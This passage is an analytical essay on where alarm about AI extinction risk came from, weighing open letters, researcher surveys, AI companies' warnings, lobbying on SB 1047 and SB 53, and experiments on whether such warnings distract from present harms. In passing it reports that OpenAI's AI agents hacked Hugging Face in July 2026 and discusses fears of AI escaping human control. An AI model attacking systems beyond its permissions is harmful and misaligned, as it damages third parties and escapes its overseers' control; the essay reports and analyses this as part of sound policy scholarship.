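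The press covered the letter heavily but focused mostly on a few famous signers. Within days *Time* published an essay in which Yudkowsky called a six-month pause far too little and said governments should be willing to bomb illegal data centers. A Fox News reporter then asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die. Critics also made the news, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose paper on the dangers of language models FLI had cited. They objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected the people whom AI companies were already harming. The interest-group model predicts such disputes, because claims-makers with different causes compete for the same attention.

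The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that the researcher Dan Hendrycks had co-founded a year earlier, published its statement on May 30. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, proposed the one-sentence format and helped develop the text. Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million six months earlier, and FTX had given it $6.5 million before going bankrupt.

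Hundreds of researchers signed the statement, among them Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, though none of them had signed FLI's letter. Several British newspapers put the statement on their front pages. Ahmed and colleagues say the idea that AI threatens human existence became a regular subject of news coverage in under a year, and that policymakers in America and Europe began turning to the AI safety community for solutions.

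### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know whether the pause letter's signers believed what it said. As students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer from MIT, 143 emails in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers, including professors, company executives and retired academics on five continents. They admit the sample is very small and biased. But the people quoted read and approved how the paper presents them, which gives some protection against misquotation.

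Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

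The signatories signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter did that. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market.

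Most of the interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Many were worried about misinformation, fraud, the concentration of power in a few companies, and systems that even their makers can't explain. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called it all "bad engineering". A few shared FLI's main fear. James Koppel, a software specialist, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and described the letter as an attempt to find common ground among as many people as possible.

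In the terms Joel Best used for the missing-children campaign, the letter's signers roughly shared a prescription, to slow down, but disagreed about the grounds. The 50,000 signatures are therefore very weak evidence of how many experts feared extinction, although news coverage encouraged people to read them that way. The Center for AI Safety's statement is better evidence. It has far fewer names, but its only claim is about extinction, so it gave signers who were mainly worried about misinformation nothing else to endorse.

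### What surveys of AI researchers found

People who sign letters select themselves, so their signatures don't show what the rest of their profession thinks. To find out, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, offered payment, and got 2,778 replies, which they reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put at least a 10 percent chance on an outcome that bad.

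The 2023 answers are still the standard numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question in November 2026 and used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, belongs to the network, and this limits the survey's value as an independent check on it. Ahmed and colleagues list forecasting among the community's core activities. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the survey and regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encourage speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

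The survey's director, Katja Grace, answers many such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Almost no one quit when they reached the extinction questions. Most important, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so activists can't have produced that figure by flooding the survey.

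That last result clears the survey of one kind of bias, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. From them, 5 percent may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The answers were also inconsistent. When Grace and colleagues asked a different random group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was 10 percent, although a disaster from one cause can't be more probable than a disaster from any cause. Grace herself says people should treat the figures as rough estimates.

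In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London instead let researchers answer in their own words. In June and July 2024 they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate.

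The 3.4 percent depends on how the answers were sorted. "Alignment and control" (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) were counted as separate categories. Counting all five categories, at most 12 percent of the researchers named something close to existential risk, and probably fewer did, because one answer could fall into several categories. 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, which fits poorly with the idea that the researchers consider AI a normal technology.

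Each team criticizes the other's methods, and AI Impacts has the better case on response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They invited 99,516 people and analyzed 4,260 responses, a rate of 4.3 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the AI Impacts survey. Both rates are too low to establish what the people who didn't respond think.

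The two results are compatible. Grace's team asked for a probability, while the UCL team measured something closer to how much the risk was on researchers' minds. The typical AI researcher seems to have acknowledged a real chance of catastrophe when asked, but otherwise thought about other things.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 with almost identical questions, but had not published the results when Grace wrote the *FAQ*. Other recent surveys cover catastrophes more broadly, and their results depend heavily on how they define one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 on current trends, but losses of $100 billion counted as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an AI catastrophe much more strictly,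 as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid.

Opinion about policy may have moved further. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

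So the alarm came only partly from the middle ranks of a profession. The campaign came from a small network, several of whose founders were not AI researchers. Well-known members of the profession endorsed it, and most of the others held views compatible with the warning but did not promote it.

### The six tests

A few writers raised the alarm first, followed by institutes, donors, researchers who signed open letters, and finally the press. That order fits the interest-group model much better than the grassroots model. The objectivist account predicts that the people closest to the evidence will react first, but the early writers Yudkowsky and Bostrom were reasoning about machines that nobody had built, and Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades, joined the public warnings only in 2023.

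But members of the network had been making their case since the early 2000s, and for most of that time few people listened. They gained wide attention only within months of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when millions of people could try the technology. This favors the objectivist account, or at least the view that campaigners needed an event they hadn't created. The biggest donations also came in 2021 and 2022, however, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the technology by dates alone.

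The evidence mostly suggests that the people raising the alarm believed what they said. The founders worked on the problem for years when it brought them more ridicule than money. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. In September 2026 CBS News reported that an Anthropic researcher saw more than a 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans", after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The record of the pause letter's signers is more mixed. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, thirteen days before the date on the letter, and several of the signers interviewed by two students, Struckman and Kupiec, had signed claims they rejected. That looks like ordinary coalition politics, which the interest-group model allows for. The signers' openness about their reasons is hard to reconcile with a plot.

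As for who gained, the organizations did, in donations, recruits and access to officials, as they would have if the danger were real.

One test is to look at researchers the campaign was less likely to have reached. AI Impacts found the same 5 percent median among researchers who had hardly thought about the subject, and a higher median among those who had taken their first degrees in Asia, although the network's main institutes and donors were in America and Britain. Neither group was isolated from the campaign, since films, colleagues and the news reach everyone, and many researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. Still, if the network had created the belief, it should have been weaker in these groups. In the UCL answers, few researchers brought up existential risk unprompted, which suggests that the network's contribution was to make the risk a priority.

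Ordinary people do not appear to have led experts in fearing an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62 percent and the general public 35 percent. Yet the British public is more negative than researchers about AI overall. In an official survey that O'Donovan and colleagues use for comparison, 28 percent of the public thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 9 percent of researchers. This combination of a more negative view of AI and a lower estimate of disaster is hard to explain if fear of catastrophe began with the public.

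No leading organization in the network has renounced its position, so it is not possible to test whether concern would fall if one did. The collapse of FTX is only a partial substitute for that test. It removed one of the field's biggest new donors in November 2022, yet concern rose sharply the following spring. That counts against the idea that Bankman-Fried's money was sustaining the alarm. It is weaker evidence about the network as a whole, because other donors remained and recipients had already spent part of the FTX grants.

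Funding arrived about eight years before public concern, counting from Musk's gift to FLI. However, the founders had already formed their beliefs by then, and a donor who saw a real danger early would have given money at the same time. Nobody appears to have compared similar universities or countries with and without such grants for the period before 2023.

On balance, the interest-group model best describes the events of 2023. A small, well-funded network turned a belief that many researchers held tentatively into front-page news. The elite-engineered model fits worst, though it has some relevance because three chief executives signed the second statement.

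### Would a real danger have looked the same?

Defenders of the letters can accept nearly all of this history and reply that experts who discover a real danger also set up institutes, raise money and write to the newspapers. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did much the same after 1974, when they worked out that the gases in spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. They campaigned against an industry that called the theory speculative, and scientists in Antarctica reported the ozone hole in 1985.

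But experts also organize around dangers that fail to materialize. Paul Ehrlich, a sincere and qualified biologist, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he helped found an organization to campaign on the issue. Famines on that scale never came. A sociologist in 1975 would have had trouble telling the two campaigns apart by their structure.

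An expert warning is therefore weaker evidence of danger the more likely experts would have been to issue it without the danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious danger at 2 percent, and thinks experts would issue a warning with a probability of 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it weren't. After the warning, that person should put the chance of danger at about 6 percent. Now suppose a rich and committed network already exists, ready to produce a letter in either case, and the 0.3 becomes 0.8. The same warning then raises the chance from 2 percent to only about 2.2 percent. The suspicion about funding is sound to the extent that the donations make the existence of an open letter much weaker evidence of danger.

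The calculation ignores differences among the signers. A warning from an employee of an institute that exists to warn about AI is close to the 0.8 case. Hinton is the clearest exception, because the network hadn't made his career and the warning implied that his life's work might end badly. Bengio is a less clear one, since Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, but his reputation didn't depend on that grant. Asking why these two changed their minds is a better way to use the letters as evidence about AI than counting the other signatures.

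## AI companies that warn about their own products

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and continued to build the technology. Drug companies and car makers don't usually give the public such severe warnings about their own products. Some critics think the AI companies issue these warnings because they are good for business. If the critics are right, the alarm about AI is a modern case of the elite-engineered model.

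### An inverted panic

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for this view. It argues that alarm about AI resembles the panics Cohen described, with sensational coverage, worried experts and calls for exceptional measures, but is inverted in two respects. In their account, the chief executives, chief scientists and main investors of the leading AI laboratories raise the alarm, a role that editors, bishops and politicians played in Cohen's panics. The folk devil is no longer a group of unruly teenagers but an imaginary, superhuman version of the companies' own software.

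On their account, a company that says its technology could destroy civilization is also advertising how powerful the technology is. Licensing schemes, and rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power, may hurt small developers and open-source projects more than large laboratories. Arguments about whether a future machine might escape human control also draw attention away from working conditions and from AI's use of electricity, water and copyrighted material. Luccioni and LaCroix add that protesters who attack "AI" as one menacing thing unintentionally help the companies, because nobody in particular is then responsible for what it does. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents made a security failure by OpenAI look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology.

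In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse and fill the debate with possible future harms, so that the documented ones look small. He doubts that they planned this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

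The argument needs four premises:

1. AI developers lead the warnings.
2. They know that the warnings are exaggerated.
3. The warnings sell products or win favorable rules.
4. The warnings draw attention away from present harms.

The second premise separates an engineered panic from a sincere one that happens to benefit the people spreading it. Luccioni and LaCroix imply this premise when they write that industry elites have "actively cultivated and weaponised" the alarm, but they argue from what the companies gain and don't examine what executives privately believe.

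### Do developers lead the warnings?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superhuman AI long before OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so the companies did not start the alarm. Some of their founders got the idea from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In February 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

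US officials had encountered the idea that AI could cause human extinction before companies raised it in 2023. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave people "extinct at worst". This counts against Kayser-Bril's claim that documents such as those the US government published in 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. He is right that officials once set the subject aside, since the report concluded that such worries should have little influence on current policy.

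Luccioni and LaCroix's own evidence is mixed. They attribute the warnings of existential risk in their introduction to some of the field's most revered researchers, and only two of the six alarming headlines they quote name a company or its chief executive.

Many developers reject the warnings. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction, and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Even the argument that existential risk is a distraction has support inside the industry. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a well-known version of that argument by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, has four authors, one of whom is a vice president at Google.

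A milder version of the premise is true. Reporters find it harder to ignore a company that says its own AI is dangerous than a philosopher who says AI is dangerous. The companies also run most of the tests on their unreleased models, so the public increasingly depends on them for evidence of danger. This makes them something like what Hall and colleagues called "primary definers", the officials whose statements set the terms of an issue.

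But campaigners can act without the companies' support. In October 2025, when several developers were playing down the need for regulation, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

### Do they believe what they say?

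Some of the OpenAI founders' private messages became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. In 2017, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that they feared one person might use AI to become a dictator.

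These emails are good evidence, though not perfect. Altman was courting a rich man known to fear AI, so he had a reason to sound worried, but OpenAI had no product to advertise in 2015. Lawsuits against cigarette makers eventually uncovered memos in which the companies acknowledged dangers they publicly denied. The equivalent for AI would be a memo in which executives call the danger trivial while warning the public about it, and no such memo seems to have become public.

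Altman's policy positions are harder to defend. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the later attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that he afterwards said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

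Altman asked for licenses when OpenAI was ahead and Washington was interested, then dropped the idea when a new administration disliked regulation. A cynic would call this opportunism, and the 2025 reversal does look like it, because the models had become more capable in the meantime, which gave anyone worried about them more reason to want licenses. The change in 2026 fits sincerity better, since it followed an alarming event at his own company. Neither change is much evidence of whether he thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, because a person can believe that and still oppose a particular law, for instance from fear that China would build powerful AI first.

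Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned more consistently. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called on the industry to slow down. He argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa on the company's earlier appeal for a way to slow or pause development: "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down".

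On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

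The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic's delay will slow AI very little. Its model estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which the group considers slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

The same group expects another of Amodei's measures to have more effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*,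 put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not an independent check. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he likens the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

How well the delay tests Anthropic's sincerity depends on how much it costs the company, which the forecasts don't measure. Two or three days of lost progress suggests a modest cost, but a late product can lose customers even if research hardly slows, and 100 engineers are expensive. Investors seemed untroubled. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. That is one morning's trading, and Amodei had announced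 other things in the same essay, but the rise makes it hard to present the delay as a painful sacrifice by shareholders.

Amodei (2026) also rejects a pause in AI development, the step that would cost his company most. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Someone who fears AI could coherently hold this position, but it is also very convenient for someone who runs an AI company, so the delay is only weak evidence of sincerity.

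The behavior of employees is somewhat stronger evidence. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could hurt. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, including that the request could lead to regulatory capture and that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. The second objection is fair when aimed at executives but less so when aimed at researchers, who can resign but can't halt a company. A deliberate exaggeration would also be hard to keep secret among so many people who see the test results. None of this proves that every executive is sincere, but the second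 premise has little support and a fair amount of evidence against it.

### Do the warnings sell products?

AI companies could plausibly warn about their own products for publicity, as record producers once did by provoking outrage about ecstasy at raves. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text, and newspapers around the world covered the decision. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It wasn't selling GPT-2, but it needed investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company between the two announcements.

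A warning can also benefit a company when the speaker means it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A technology would have to be extraordinarily powerful to take over the internet or to earn that much money, so the warning and the sales pitch support each other.

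The marketing argument explains talk about AI's power better than talk about losing control of it. A warning that AI may escape human control implies that the product might not do what the customer wants, which won't appeal to a bank choosing software. Companies that want to boast can say that AI will cure diseases, as they already do. Luccioni and LaCroix also list a headline about Anthropic warning of existential risks in a filing, but this is poor evidence for either side. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to mention every danger they can think of, because investors may sue over any they leave out.

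### Do they win favorable rules?

Regulatory capture means that regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit, for example to burden smaller rivals. If AI companies raised the alarm for this purpose, we would expect them to support strict rules when legislators propose them, but they mostly haven't.

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *Time* magazine published it the following June. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, and resisted wording that would have put general-purpose models in the Act's high-risk category. In May 2023, about a week after asking the Senate to require licenses for AI, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He took this back within days.

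So OpenAI was calling for rules on powerful future systems while trying to lighten rules on the products it already had. This is the best evidence for Kayser-Bril's theory, but the rest of his European story is weaker. He says that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in September 2023 and pushed to water down much of the Act a few months later. But the Act that negotiators agreed on that December still included its rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing. The Commission's main proposal to delay those rules came in November 2025, and it cited competitiveness and red tape as the reasons. The strongest pressure to spare developers in late 2023 came from the French, German and Italian governments and from two European companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, neither of which was known for warning about extinction.

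California offers a clearer test because two bills there dealt directly with catastrophic risk. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to guard against mass casualties and other catastrophes, and would have let the state sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company, xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill.

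In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a lighter bill than SB 1047, which he had vetoed the year before. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of compliance with state rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, became a major donor to a political group that fights state AI laws.

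The best-known charge of capture came in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that harming start-ups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported an exemption for small firms. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

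Amodei has the stronger argument here. A law that exempts start-ups is a poor way to keep them out of the market, although the exemption ends once they grow. But the law may still help Anthropic against companies of its own size. Anthropic already published a safety plan and had promoted itself as the careful developer, so SB 53 required little change from it and made its competitors do some of the same things. It is therefore reasonable to suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture, but capture describes the industry badly, because most AI companies fought the rules that the industry's warnings seemed to call for.

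### Do they distract from present harms?

Richards and colleagues explain how the distraction is supposed to work. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose what to pay for. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If everyone discusses extinction, less money and effort will go to surveillance, biased software and job losses, even if nobody intends it.

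*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested part of this. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions. For one group these were about existential risk, for another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and for a third about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

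The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the average rating. The last column gives adjusted p-values, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
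| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
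| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction but no less worried about immediate harms, which they still considered more likely. In Study 2, the headlines did lower the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, but this result fell just short of significance after adjustment, and the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Based on its unadjusted p-value, the Study 3 result is compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

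The experiments don't test the mechanism that Richards and colleagues describe. Participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, without having to choose among them as a legislature with limited time for debate must. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

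Google search data bear more directly than laboratory data on whether warnings about extinction took attention from other problems. If they did, searches for those problems should have fallen after the spring of 2023. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and the first open letter, searches for AI ethics rose by 1.0 standard deviation, for copyright by 1.3 and for algorithmic bias by 0.5, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. With general interest in AI held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a drop of 0.3 in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for AI ethics, but a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Most of the other associations were too weak to distinguish from zero.

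Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work mostly on present harms. Congress addressed a present harm in April 2025, when it voted to outlaw publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes.

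Nobody can observe how much attention these problems would have received if the companies had never mentioned extinction. ChatGPT made people more interested in everything to do with AI, so searches for bias could have risen and still been lower than they would have been without the companies' warnings. A foundation's 2023 grants may also reflect decisions made before the letters. The fourth premise has failed the tests researchers have managed to run, but nobody has tested the version critics care about most, which concerns legislators' and regulators' time.

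### Are AI developers an elite or an interest group?

AI companies are plainly an elite by wealth, and their control of the test results gives them an authority that few campaigners have. But they have to persuade somebody else to act, and they often fail, whereas the judges and police chiefs in the mugging scare could act on the alarm themselves by handing out sentences and sending out patrols. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

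If AI executives count as an elite, then an elite amplified a fear that others had started. That resembles Beckett's finding about officials and drugs. It would be engineering only if the executives knew they were exaggerating, and there is little evidence that they did. The evidence fits the interest-group model much better. Interest groups act from both conviction and self-interest, lobby for some rules and against others, and disagree among themselves. For now, the companies behave in politics like a very rich lobby. The elite label would fit better if a company could block any rule it disliked or write the rules itself.

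The interest-group label makes the inverted-panic thesis more accurate and much less damaging to the companies. A developer that believes its own warning and profits from it is roughly like a charity that raises money by describing a disease.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed a model in 1983 that explains such alliances without settling who is sincere. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial interest in keeping the bans because they closed legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other.

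Yandle thought the details of a rule often show the bootleggers' influence. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power plants had to install equipment to remove sulfur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal from the western states. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, but the rule also gave eastern producers of high-sulfur coal what they wanted, by keeping power companies from simply switching to cleaner coal.

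The investor Marc Andreessen applied Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in June 2023, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives as bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from competition. The model fits California's SB 53 moderately well, since safety groups and Anthropic both backed the bill and Anthropic could expect some advantage from it. It fits the state's SB 1047 badly because the largest companies opposed that bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a poor match for Yandle's bootleggers because he often warns publicly about AI, while they kept quiet and left the moral argument to the Baptists.

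In November 2026 an equally odd alliance criticized Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on November 18, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The center also published the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023.

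Constantin reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that the signers include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, who wants it to stop, also signed. Most of the prominent signers are professors, writers and campaigners with no obvious commercial stake. Someone looking for bootleggers could start with the signers who run AI companies. Wolf's company depends on openly shared models, which strict rules could restrict, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, now runs another AI start-up. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI.

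Yandle's model explains this coalition only in part, because the Baptists and the bootleggers wanted the same law and the statement doesn't ask for a law. Soares and Verdon could not agree on a bill, even though they can agree that Anthropic is untrustworthy. The statement is more informative about the inverted-panic thesis. If AI companies had manufactured the fear of extinction, we would not expect leading campaigners against extinction to attack the company that warns about it most. These campaigners evidently believe Anthropic's warnings and accuse the company of ignoring them.

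A lawsuit accuses the companies of something closer to bootlegging, alleging that their public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei called for the slowdown on Saturday, September 12, 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to Parekh. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

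A joint slowdown makes economic sense for the companies. Each spends enormous sums because it expects the others to do the same, and if all of them slowed down together they could save money without losing customers to one another. The leader would gain most, since it would keep its lead. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wrote in his essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver.

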